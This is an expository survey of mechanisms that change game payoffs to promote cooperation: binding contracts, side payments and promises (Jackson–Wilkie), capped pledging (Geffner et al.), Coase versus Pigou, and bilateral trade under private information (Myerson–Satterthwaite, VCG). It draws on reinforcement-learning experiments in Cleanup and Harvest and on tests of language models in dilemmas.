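# Changing the game instead of the agents: contracts, side payments and learned planners

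## How a game's payoffs can be changed, and by whom

In a social dilemma, all players would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, fear, or that defecting brings a higher payoff whatever the others do. Examples include sharing a fishery and maintaining an irrigation system. One remedy is to give the players different goals, so that each cares what happens to the others. Another is to leave their goals alone and change the payoffs through gifts, fines, contracts, taxes or subsidies. Economists have studied such changes for about a century, and computer scientists now test them on artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

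### One game, before and after a contract

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small case. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

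If the other player cooperates, a player gets 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are −2 for defecting and −3 for cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so both players defect and each gets −2, although each would have gotten −1 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose the two sign a contract before they play: whoever defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. A lone defector's payoff falls from 0 to −1.5, and the cooperator's rises from −3 to −1.5. Cooperating now pays −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Each player is as selfish as before and cooperates anyway. Any payment above 1 would do, since 1 is what defecting used to gain. Both have reason to sign, too, because refusal leads back to −2 each. (The joint signature matters. Payments that each player promises on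 its own do not achieve cooperation here, a result that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, take from the economic literature.)

This is a normal-form game, which has a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. The players each choose once, simultaneously. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, as defecting does before the contract and cooperating does after it. It weakly dominates if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower sum, and the player who named more then gives $2 to the one who named less. Naming $4 weakly dominates naming $5 because the two do equally well against $2 or $3, and $4 does better against $4 or $5.

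A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The contract changes the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

### Changing the agents instead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the other route. They worked with reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to raise the reward they receive, and they added feelings of a sort to that reward. The formula comes from behavioural economics. For two players it reads:

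utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

The α term acts like envy and the β term like guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt lowers the payoff from defecting against a cooperator to −3β, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating once β exceeds one third. But against a defector, cooperating yields −3 − 3α and defecting yields −2, so defecting is better however strong the envy is. Two guilt-prone players can sustain cooperation, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and a guilt-prone player who cooperates with a selfish one gets −3. The contract removes both problems in this game.

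Researchers have tried many ways to change agents' rewards. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) lists added rewards for curiosity, prosocial behaviour and causal influence on others, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with a preference for equal rewards. These methods all assume that someone can modify the agents themselves. Hughes and colleagues also had to let each agent observe a running average of everyone else's rewards.

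The equivalent for language models is to prompt them to adopt a prosocial persona or finetune them towards moral choices. Tewolde and colleagues object that both methods depend on well-meaning users or providers to apply them. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in one-shot dilemmas, and all except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. When they simulated a population in which better-scoring models spread, the more cooperative ones died out. Because the prompts had told every model to maximise its own points, the experiment is weak evidence about the models' dispositions, but it is better evidence that cooperation based on goodwill fares badly when selection rewards individual score.

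Changing the game assumes that agents respond to incentives, that somebody can see what they do, that payments arrive, and that somebody knows which behaviour to reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) argues that the last assumption is a problem for peer rewards and sanctions, because these methods typically presuppose a suitable reward structure, which is hard to specify in games of mixed motives.

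Changing an agent and changing the game can look alike in a simulation, since both add a term to the reward that a learner maximises, but the term comes from different sources. A developer who builds guilt into an agent changes only that agent's reward. A contract transfers reward from one player to another, and it works on agents from unrelated developers.

### Games that unfold over time

Most dilemmas take more than one move. In a Markov game the world is in some state, all agents act, each receives its own reward, and the joint action (with some chance) determines the next state. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of

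r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Welfare is the sum of these values over all agents.

Training several reinforcement learners in one Markov game is harder than training one alone. Programmers often treat the other agents as part of a learner's environment, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is exact only while the others keep their behaviour fixed. When all the agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. A change of payoffs that makes cooperation an equilibrium in theory may therefore still fail to produce cooperation in training.

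Two small video games recur in experiments on these questions. Hughes and colleagues ran both on a grid with five agents. Each agent sees only the squares around it and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field some way from a river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at saturation. Every episode starts with the river just past that point, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river misses the apples in the field. Economists call this a public goods problem because one player gives up reward to provide something that all share.

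In *Harvest*, the chance per step that an apple regrows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares: zero if there are none, 0.5 per cent for one, 2 per cent for two and 5 per cent for three or more. A patch picked bare therefore never recovers. This is a commons problem, because each agent does best in the short run by picking fast, while the group does best if its members hold back.

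To check that these worlds really are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to defect, for example by taking away their ability to clean, and forced or nudged others to cooperate. They then plotted what another agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given each number of cooperators among the rest. To count as a dilemma, a game had to make universal cooperation pay each agent more than universal defection and more than being exploited. It also had to involve greed (defecting pays more when many others cooperate), fear (defecting pays more when few do), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Cleanup and Harvest met these conditions. The rules vary between papers, and so does the severity of the dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues found that Harvest with two agents was hardly a dilemma on their grid, because the agents had room to keep out of each other's way.

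Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two settled into cleaning steadily and the total harvest was large. But this required nearly every agent to be guilty, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". In Harvest, guilt helped only a little.

Cleanup also shows why Nash equilibrium is too loose a standard once agents can make offers. Suppose one agent can offer to pay another for each piece of waste it removes, as the binding contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues allow. The second agent's policy is never to clean, paid or unpaid, so the first offers nothing. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the second agent's refusal is an empty threat, because if the contract were in force, that agent would rather clean and take the money. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by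 requiring that the strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the game on, including points that play never reaches.

### Where the payoff comes from

A rule can make cooperation dominant without moving payoff from one player to another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, three rules of the same size all do it:

| Rule | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
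| No rule | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A defector pays 1.5 to the other player | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |
| An outsider pays 1.5 to each cooperator | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A defector loses 1.5 and nobody receives it | −1, −1 | −3, −1.5 | −3.5, −3.5 |

The transfer between players is budget-balanced. It neither adds nor destroys payoff, so the total in every column stays the same. The outside subsidy raises the two players' combined payoff from −4 to +1, but 3 of those 5 units are the outsider's money. The outsider pays the most when the policy succeeds and everyone cooperates. The fine, by contrast, destroys no payoff as long as nobody defects, but it makes mutual defection much worse than before. This matters for learners because they defect many times before they find out how much they lose by it.

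The original Cleanup and Harvest contain an extreme fine of this kind. An agent can fire a beam that takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from its target's, and no agent receives the 51. Envious agents in Harvest used the beam against agents that took too many apples. This did preserve the apples, but Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" because the fines took away so much of the reward.

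All these sums assume transferable payoff, meaning that when one player gives up a unit, the other gains exactly a unit. Money between firms comes close to meeting this assumption. Tewolde and colleagues give a counterexample: an object with sentimental value to its owner is worth less to anyone who receives it. In a simulated game, the assumption holds by construction because the researcher subtracts a number from one player's reward and adds it to another's.

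### A tax from outside or a bargain between the parties

Both main ideas for changing payoffs come from twentieth-century economics and concern externalities, which are benefits or harms that an activity brings to people who neither pay nor receive compensation for them. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou's examples of harm include factory smoke and rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land from an estate that preserves game. His example of a benefit is a lighthouse, which many passing ships use without paying a toll. The investor counts only the private return and so invests too much where others bear a loss and too little where others gain. Pigou proposes that the state tax activities that harm others and subsidise those that benefit them. He argues that a contract between two parties cannot correct this when the harm falls on somebody outside the contract.

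Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed the remedy with an example about cattle. A rancher's steers stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. A herd of two destroys 3 tons a year and a herd of three destroys 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays that $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer therefore costs him $3 either way. He will remove it if it is worth $2 to him and keep it if it is worth $4, whichever law applies. The law determines who pays whom but does not change the size of the herd.

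That conclusion holds if bargaining is free, and Coase said explicitly that it is not. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Any of these steps can cost more than the bargain would gain. Coase also noticed that the rancher might enlarge his herd beforehand to extract a bigger payment, but he set this aside because he assumed it would not change the long-run outcome. That assumption is less safe when agents learn which actions are rewarded.

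Much of the dispute between Pigou and Coase depends on how many people are harmed. Pigou is right about contracts that leave out the injured neighbour. Coase makes the neighbour a party to the contract, which is easy with one farmer but nearly impossible with a city full of people breathing smoke. Coase accepted that government regulation may work better for smoke, but warned that officials are fallible, open to political pressure and costly to maintain. A tax, unlike a bargain, also requires an official to know how large the damage is. Contracts and side payments between artificial agents build on Coase's idea of bargaining, while planners that learn taxes or rewards build on Pigou's idea of state intervention.

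### Five questions

Whatever its ancestry, a scheme that changes payoffs has to settle who writes the rule, who funds it, who observes behaviour, who enforces the rule and who may change it. The contract, the bargain and the tax settle them differently:

| | Contract in the prisoner's dilemma | Bargain over the cattle | Tax on smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rule?** | One player proposes, the other must accept | Rancher and farmer, starting from their legal rights | The state |
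| **Who funds it?** | Whoever defects | The rancher if he is liable, the farmer if not | The factory owner |
| **Who observes behaviour?** | The program that runs the game | Rancher and farmer, at their own expense | Officials, who must also price the damage |
| **Who enforces it?** | The same program | The courts | The state |
| **Who may change it?** | Nobody while it is in force | Rancher and farmer, by a new bargain | The state |

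The contract's column is neat because the contract runs in a simulation. Christoffersen and colleagues write the transfer directly into the agents' rewards, so an agent may still defect but cannot break the contract and keep the money. Outside a simulation, someone has to be paid to watch the players and collect the transfers, and that person or institution may make mistakes or have interests of its own.

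## Payments promised before play, when all payoffs are known

In Coase's cattle example only the rancher harms the farmer, but in a social dilemma every player's choice affects the others, so each may want to pay the others to act differently. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked which payments selfish players would offer. They removed the obstacles Coase had listed by assuming that all players know all payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and a court enforces them. Even so, the players often fail to reach an efficient (welfare-maximising) outcome, because each uses its promises to change the others' incentives in its own favour.

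The model has two stages. In the first, all players announce at the same moment what they will pay to whom for each combination of actions. In the second, having seen all the promises, they choose their actions. If the players choose the actions x, player i ends up with

Uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ [tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x)]

where vᵢ(x) is i's payoff in the original game, tⱼᵢ(x) is what player j promised to pay i if x happened, and tᵢⱼ(x) is what i promised j. Promised payments cannot be negative, so nobody can threaten to take money from another player.

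A promise binds the player who makes it and, unlike a contract, does not need anyone else's consent. A recipient who dislikes a promise can neutralise it only by promising the same money back. Players may also promise to pay if they themselves take a certain action. This works like posting a bond, since a player who will owe 10 for defecting has a strong reason not to defect.

### How the offers unravel

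Jackson and Wilkie's main example is a public good. Two people can each contribute one unit. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, the second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing costs the contributor 5.

| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Withhold** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Withholding is better by 2 against a contributor and by 1 against someone who withholds, so nobody contributes.

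When both contribute, a player who switched to withholding would gain 2 and cost the other 3. The other should therefore be willing to pay 2 to prevent it. Suppose each promises the other 2 for contributing:

| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Withhold** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing now weakly dominates withholding. It pays the same against a contributor and 1 more against someone who withholds.

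But the players also choose their promises, and the row player has a better one. Let the column player's promise of 2 stand. The row player drops its own and instead promises the column player 1 + ε for each contribution that either of them makes, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε | −ε, 3 + ε |
| **Row withholds** | 3 − ε, ε | 0, 0 |

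The row player now does better by withholding, whatever the column player does. Knowing this, the column player contributes alone, because contributing earns ε and withholding earns 0. The row player ends up with 3 − ε instead of 2, the column player gets almost nothing, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.

The row player's promise to pay for its own contribution rules out a second equilibrium, in which the row player contributes alone and gets 1. That equilibrium would exist if the row player paid only for the column player's contribution. The extra payment removes it by cancelling just over half of the 2 that the column player offers, which leaves the row player too little to make contributing worthwhile.

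The column player can do the same to the row player, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium. This two-stage game has only inefficient equilibria, in which the players choose their promises at random.

### Solo payoffs

To find out which outcomes can withstand this kind of manipulation, Jackson and Wilkie ask how much each player could get if it alone could make promises. They call this the player's solo payoff:

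uᵢˢ = sup over tᵢ of [ min over the resulting Nash equilibria of i's expected payoff ]

Player i chooses its best promise, assuming the players will then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for i. In the public-goods game, the row player promises to pay the column player 1 + ε for contributing. The row player then withholds, the column player contributes, and the row player gets 3 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the row player's solo payoff is 3, and by symmetry so is the column player's.

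Jackson and Wilkie prove that in a two-player game no outcome can last unless it gives each player at least its solo payoff. The result covers equilibria in which the players do not randomise over promises or over the actions they end up playing. A player who got less could cancel the other player's promises by promising to hand back every payment, and add its own best solo promise. In the public-goods game the solo payoffs sum to 6 and no outcome yields more than 4 in total, so every outcome leaves at least one player with a reason to change its promises.

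For an outcome that was already a Nash equilibrium of the original game, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Any other outcome needs promises to make it an equilibrium, and these can give a player new ways to manipulate the game. Jackson and Wilkie therefore recalculate the solo payoffs with the smallest such promises already in place.

The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. Jackson and Wilkie change the example so that each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if both withhold, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the other player gets 4. Withholding still dominates, but promises can now sustain mutual contribution. A player who withholds and pays the other just enough to contribute alone must hand over 1, which leaves 3, no more than it would get if both contributed.

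The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2. A defector must pay the other player 1 to cooperate alone, which leaves the defector with −1, the same as under mutual cooperation. Each player can promise to pay the other 1 if it alone defects, and neither can then gain by changing its promise. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result from the economic literature that individually promised payments do not achieve cooperation. That result therefore holds for the public-goods payoffs but not for these.

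Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had. Jackson and Wilkie show this with the following game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without promises, (Top, Left) is an equilibrium and has the highest welfare, 4. But the row player prefers (Middle, Centre). The row player can promise to pay the column player 4 if the row player chooses anything except Middle, plus a small amount if the column player chooses Centre. Middle is then the row player's dominant action, Centre is the column player's best reply, and the row player gets nearly 3. The column player can bring about (Bottom, Right) in the same way. Both solo payoffs are 3, so (Top, Left) cannot remain an equilibrium outcome once both players can make promises.

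Most of the money promised in this way is never paid. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In their version, welfare is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. The row player promises to pay 20 if that happens. This makes swerving too risky for the row player, so it goes straight and the column player has to swerve. Welfare drops to 2, but the row player gets 2 instead of 1 and pays nothing.

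Coase's conclusion does hold when only one party harms the other, as when a steel mill's output affects a laundry. The victim pays the polluter, and the polluter gains nothing by making promises itself. Two firms that compete on price can also use promises to sustain a monopoly price, which is efficient only if one ignores their customers. If the same firms compete on quantity, collusion fails. Promises also usually fail to make the use of shared resources efficient, because each user would like to pay the other to take less while it takes more itself.

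### Three or more players

With at least three players, promises can support any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In a symmetric public-goods game, for instance, promises can support full contribution.

The reason is that, with three or more players, a player can commit to an action in a way that no single opponent can undo. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if it departs from an agreed action. With two players, the recipient can cancel this commitment by promising to pay M back. With three, the player who departs owes 2M. To cancel the commitment, one opponent would have to refund the full 2M while receiving only M.

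The same logic applies to bad outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, including the one in which nobody contributes. With two players, promises sometimes eliminate a bad equilibrium. In a coordination game where each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ, only the equilibrium in which both choose A survives. Groups of three or more can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than pairs, but they can also remain in a bad equilibrium that promises would have eliminated between two players.

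Two players can gain the same advantage by adding a third party that has no actions and no stake of its own. It acts as an escrow agent, holding deposits that the players lose if they break the agreement. The result assumes that players act alone. If all but one can coordinate their promises, they can jointly undo the last player's commitment, and the problem of the two-player game returns.

Different rules for making and refusing offers can reverse the effect of group size. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model players who may decline to join negotiations over how they will behave. Two players always reach an efficient outcome in this model, but larger groups sometimes cannot.

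### Narrower promises and the right to refuse

Before Jackson and Wilkie, several economists had reached a more hopeful result for public goods. Guttman in 1978 and Varian in 1994, among others, studied matching schemes, in which one person promises to add to or reimburse another's contribution at some rate, and found that such promises lead to efficient contributions in their models. Donors to public radio make this kind of promise when they match what listeners give, and the promises of 2 in the public-goods game are another example.

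Jackson and Wilkie trace the disagreement to the promises each model permits. In the matching schemes, a player can pay only in proportion to what others contribute. The row player's profitable deviation also included a payment for its own contribution, and the schemes don't allow such payments. Without that payment, the row player may keep its rate at 2, because cutting it risks ending up in the equilibrium where it alone contributes and gets 1.

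The exclusion is fragile because each player would gain by breaking it and because people do make the forbidden kind of promise. Jackson and Wilkie note that real donors offer to match any contributions, not just other people's. Someone with authority over both players would therefore have to limit the promises they can make. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to develop for this purpose where unrestricted promises fail.

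Letting players refuse payments is a less drastic remedy, but Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, found that it is not enough by itself. He took the same public-goods game and let each player state in advance which payments it would accept. If both players plan to contribute, one can still do better by refusing all payments from the other and promising to pay 1.5 if the other contributes alone. The player who does this gets 2.5, which is more than its share of the efficient outcome.

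The problem disappears in Yamada's model when acceptance can depend on the promises themselves. Each player then accepts the other's payments only if the other has promised exactly what they agreed on. If one player makes a selfish promise instead, the other refuses the payment, and both return to the original equilibrium.

Geffner and colleagues describe a simpler device with a similar effect. After seeing all the promises, the players vote, and a single objection voids everything. The players can then reach any division of the maximum welfare that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues consider this veto unrealistic because it lets players cancel other people's binding commitments. That criticism is weaker when an agreement takes effect only once everyone has signed, as in the contracts between reinforcement learners that one agent proposes and any other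 may veto.

Even a signed contract may not hold if the parties can still make further promises on their own, because a player can use such a promise to undo part of the contract. Jackson and Wilkie suggest either a clause that forbids other contracts between the parties or terms that leave nobody anything to gain from one. For example, the players could agree to split the total payoff evenly whatever happens. In the public-goods game, each would then get 2 if both contribute, 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, and further promises could not improve on 2 for either player.

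Researchers disagree somewhat about whether it would help to let the players take turns making promises. Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order changes little as long as everyone can respond. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, however, finds that alternating offers preserve more efficient equilibria of a certain type than simultaneous ones do.

### Pledges in small steps

Geffner and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the players free to choose their promises but limits how much they can promise at a time. Each round goes as follows:

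1. Every player pledges payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a cap δ per outcome. It may pledge the money to other players or pledge to burn it.
2. The pledges become public and permanently change the game's payoffs.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes no, pledging ends and they play the game as it now stands.

Their example has two actions for each player:

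| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is (A, A), although (B, B) would produce a total of 7. At (B, B), the column player gets −3 and could get −2 by switching to A. If the row player could pledge any amount at once, it would offer the column player barely more than the 1 needed to close that gap. It could also commit itself to B by pledging to make a large payment if it played A. The column player would then get about −2, which is worse than it would get without any pledges.

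With a cap of 1, the row player pledges 1 on (B, B) in each of six rounds:

| Pledges so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs at (B, B)** | 10, −3 | 9, −2 | 8, −1 | 7, 0 | 6, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |

After the sixth pledge they stop and play (B, B) for payoffs of 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, both stop pledging and play A, which gives them 0 each.

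The cap keeps this threat credible. At (A, A), a player who switches alone loses 2, and an unexpected pledge in a single round can reduce that loss by at most 1, so (A, A) remains an equilibrium. Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, one large promise could remove that equilibrium before anyone could react.

The general theorem applies to any finite game with any number of players. If a division of the maximum possible welfare gives every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then for some cap δ above zero, the pledging game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly this division.

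The starting equilibrium must also be non-degenerate: every action a player leaves unused must be strictly worse for it than those it uses, and where players randomise, the equations for their probabilities must have a single solution. A small change to the payoffs then leaves an equilibrium close to the original, which the players can use as a punishment. Most equilibria satisfy this condition. Geffner and colleagues give an exception in which each player gets 5 at an equilibrium but could switch to another action and still get 5. By pledging an arbitrarily small payment, the row player breaks that equilibrium and forces an outcome that gives it 9 and the other player 2.

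If the players can burn money but not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that was better for everyone than the starting equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player pledges in small steps to destroy some of its own payoff if it defects, until defecting no longer gives it a higher payoff. When the plan works, nobody burns anything. But such threats need a stricter enforcer than payments do. Jackson and Wilkie observe that everyone may prefer to call off costly punishments of any kind once the game is over. A player who is owed money has no such reason to waive the debt.

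### An equilibrium that players still have to find

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out others, such as one in which the players stop after the first round and play the original equilibrium. There are also many ways to divide the gain, and each player prefers the division that gives it the most.

Geffner and colleagues respond to these worries by noting that their proofs specify which pledges to make, and that players could fall back on a default division such as equal shares. Pledging adds inefficient equilibria, but these cannot be much worse than the original ones, since any player can end the process after one capped round. For the remaining gap, they cite evidence that people whose interests align tend to avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them.

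That tendency would also weaken the threat that the six pledges depend on. If the row player stops after the fifth pledge, (B, B) pays 5 and 2. Under the plan, both must now play A and get nothing, but (B, B) is also an equilibrium, and both prefer it. If players avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone, the column player will accept 2 and the row player will avoid making the last pledge. The split of 4 and 3 is stable only if both players expect to carry out a punishment that hurts them both.

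The procedure may also take a long time. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of players, the number of actions and the largest payoff, and it doubles whenever the cap is halved. Geffner and colleagues give no explicit formula for a safe cap, and they expect that a cap derived from their proof would usually be far smaller than necessary. Players also need to know one another's payoffs to work out which pledges are safe and which punishment remains available, so most of the construction fails if those payoffs are private.

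## Payments when costs, values or actions are hidden

Private information can make two agents miss a worthwhile deal even if bargaining is free and both always keep their word. This differs from the failure in Jackson and Wilkie's model, where everyone knew every payoff but players used promises to manipulate one another. Suppose a payer could pay a worker to do a costly job, such as cleaning a stretch of river. The job is worth v to the payer and costs the worker c, but only the payer knows v and only the worker knows c. Doing the job adds v − c to welfare, so the worker should do it whenever v exceeds c.

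### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure always achieves this. Their own case is the sale of an object, in which c is what the object is worth to its owner. The theorem requires five conditions:

- **Independent types.** An agent's type is its private information, here v or c. Neither type gives any clue to the other.
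- **Overlapping ranges.** v can fall anywhere in one interval and c anywhere in another, and the two intervals overlap. It is therefore uncertain beforehand whether the job is worth doing.
- **Voluntary participation.** Each agent knows its own type when it decides whether to take part, and it stays out if it expects to lose.
- **Truthful reporting in equilibrium.** Each agent does best by reporting its type honestly if the other does so too.
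- **No outside subsidy.** The worker receives exactly what the payer pays.

Both agents must also be risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain.

The condition on truthful reporting excludes no bargaining procedure, even one in which agents bluff, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a program could ask both agents for their types in confidence and then make the moves that each would have made in that equilibrium. If an agent could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every procedure has a truthful equivalent with the same results, and a proof that covers all truthful schemes covers every procedure.

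Honest reporting can reduce a party's gain. Suppose the payer's value v and the worker's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A program orders the job whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If a payer with v = 0.9 and the worker both report honestly, the job gets done 90 per cent of the time at an average price of 0.675, so the payer's expected gain is 0.2025. If the payer reports 0.6 instead, the job gets done only 60 per cent of the time, but the price averages 0.45 and the payer's expected gain rises to 0.27. The worker has a similar reason to exaggerate its cost. When the payer understates v and the worker overstates c, they lose the jobs on which v is only a little above c.

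Better payments can remove the temptation, but they cost more than the deal yields. A payer can always claim a slightly lower v, so to keep it honest, its expected gain must rise with v at a rate equal to the probability that the job goes ahead. If the worker does every worthwhile job, that probability is v, the chance that c lies below v. Adding up these increases from 0 gives the payer an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all payers. By the same reasoning, the worker must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but the jobs yield only 1/6 on average, counting zero when no job is worth doing, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

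For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ P(v > t) · P(c < t) dt

This is positive whenever the ranges overlap, so some worthwhile bargains fail even without the bargaining costs that Coase blamed.

The theorem depends on c and v varying continuously. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which c is either 1 or 4 and v is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then works, because both sides accept it only when c is 1 and v is 3, which is the one case where the job is worth doing. The impossibility returns if there is even a small chance of every value in between. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade can also be possible when the value of money to an agent depends on how much it has. This exception matters more for people than for standard reinforcement learners, which add payments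 to their other rewards.

### What the agents can still gain

Without a subsidy, the two agents have to give up some worthwhile jobs. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average over the jobs that go ahead. If every worthwhile job went ahead, the average gap would be only 1/3. The best balanced scheme therefore drops the jobs where v exceeds c by less than 1/4.

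A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied earlier produces this result. Both agents name a price at the same time. If the payer's price is at least as high as the worker's, the job goes ahead at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the payer names 2v/3 + 1/12 and the worker names 2c/3 + 1/4. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the payer offers about 0.48 and the worker asks for about 0.52, so the job doesn't go ahead and they miss a joint gain of 0.2.

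This equilibrium yields 9/64 on average, or 84 per cent of the attainable 1/6. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile jobs, the least valuable ones, remain undone. The agents may instead reach an equilibrium in which the payer always offers 0 and the worker always asks for 1, so they never make a deal.

Other rules do better or worse in the uniform case:

| Rule | The worker does the job if | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
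|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds a subsidy of 1/6 | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Agents know their types only roughly, fixed price of 1/2 | v > 1/3 and c < 2/3 | 4/27 | 89% |
| Each names a price, best equilibrium | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v > 1/2 > c | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximises its own profit | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

Traders cannot manipulate a fixed price, and running the scheme does not require knowing how likely different costs and values are. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains from trade as long as the median cost is below the median value.

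In the second row, from *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023), the agents know less about their own value or cost. The payer learns only whether v is above 1/3, and the worker only whether c is below 2/3. When both conditions hold, v averages 2/3 and c averages 1/3, so both agents accept a price of 1/2. The worker sometimes does a job that costs more than it is worth, for example when v = 0.4 and c = 0.6. But the agents miss fewer worthwhile jobs, because neither can shade a report about something it does not know.

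In the last row, all payments must pass through a broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the broker earns the most by blocking every job with a gain below 1/2. This cuts the total gain to half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of what remains. Whoever runs the payments can therefore cause a larger loss than private information alone does.

### Giving up one of the conditions

With money from an outsider, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments can give agents a reason to report honestly. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) developed one version for an organisation whose head needs accurate information from the managers of its subunits. Each agent receives the benefit that the others report, minus a sum that its own report cannot affect. In the job example, whenever the reported v exceeds the reported c, the payer pays the reported c and the worker receives the reported v. Each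 agent's report affects whether the job goes ahead but not the price that agent pays or receives, so honesty is its best policy even if the other agent lies. This is a stronger guarantee than the theorem requires.

This gives up the balanced budget. Whoever runs the scheme collects c and pays out v on every job, and so loses the job's entire gain, v − c. The loss averages 1/6, which is the subsidy calculated earlier. The head of an organisation may be willing to bear it, but two independent agents have nobody to cover it. *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, notes that payments of this kind rarely balance except for certain quadratic utilities.

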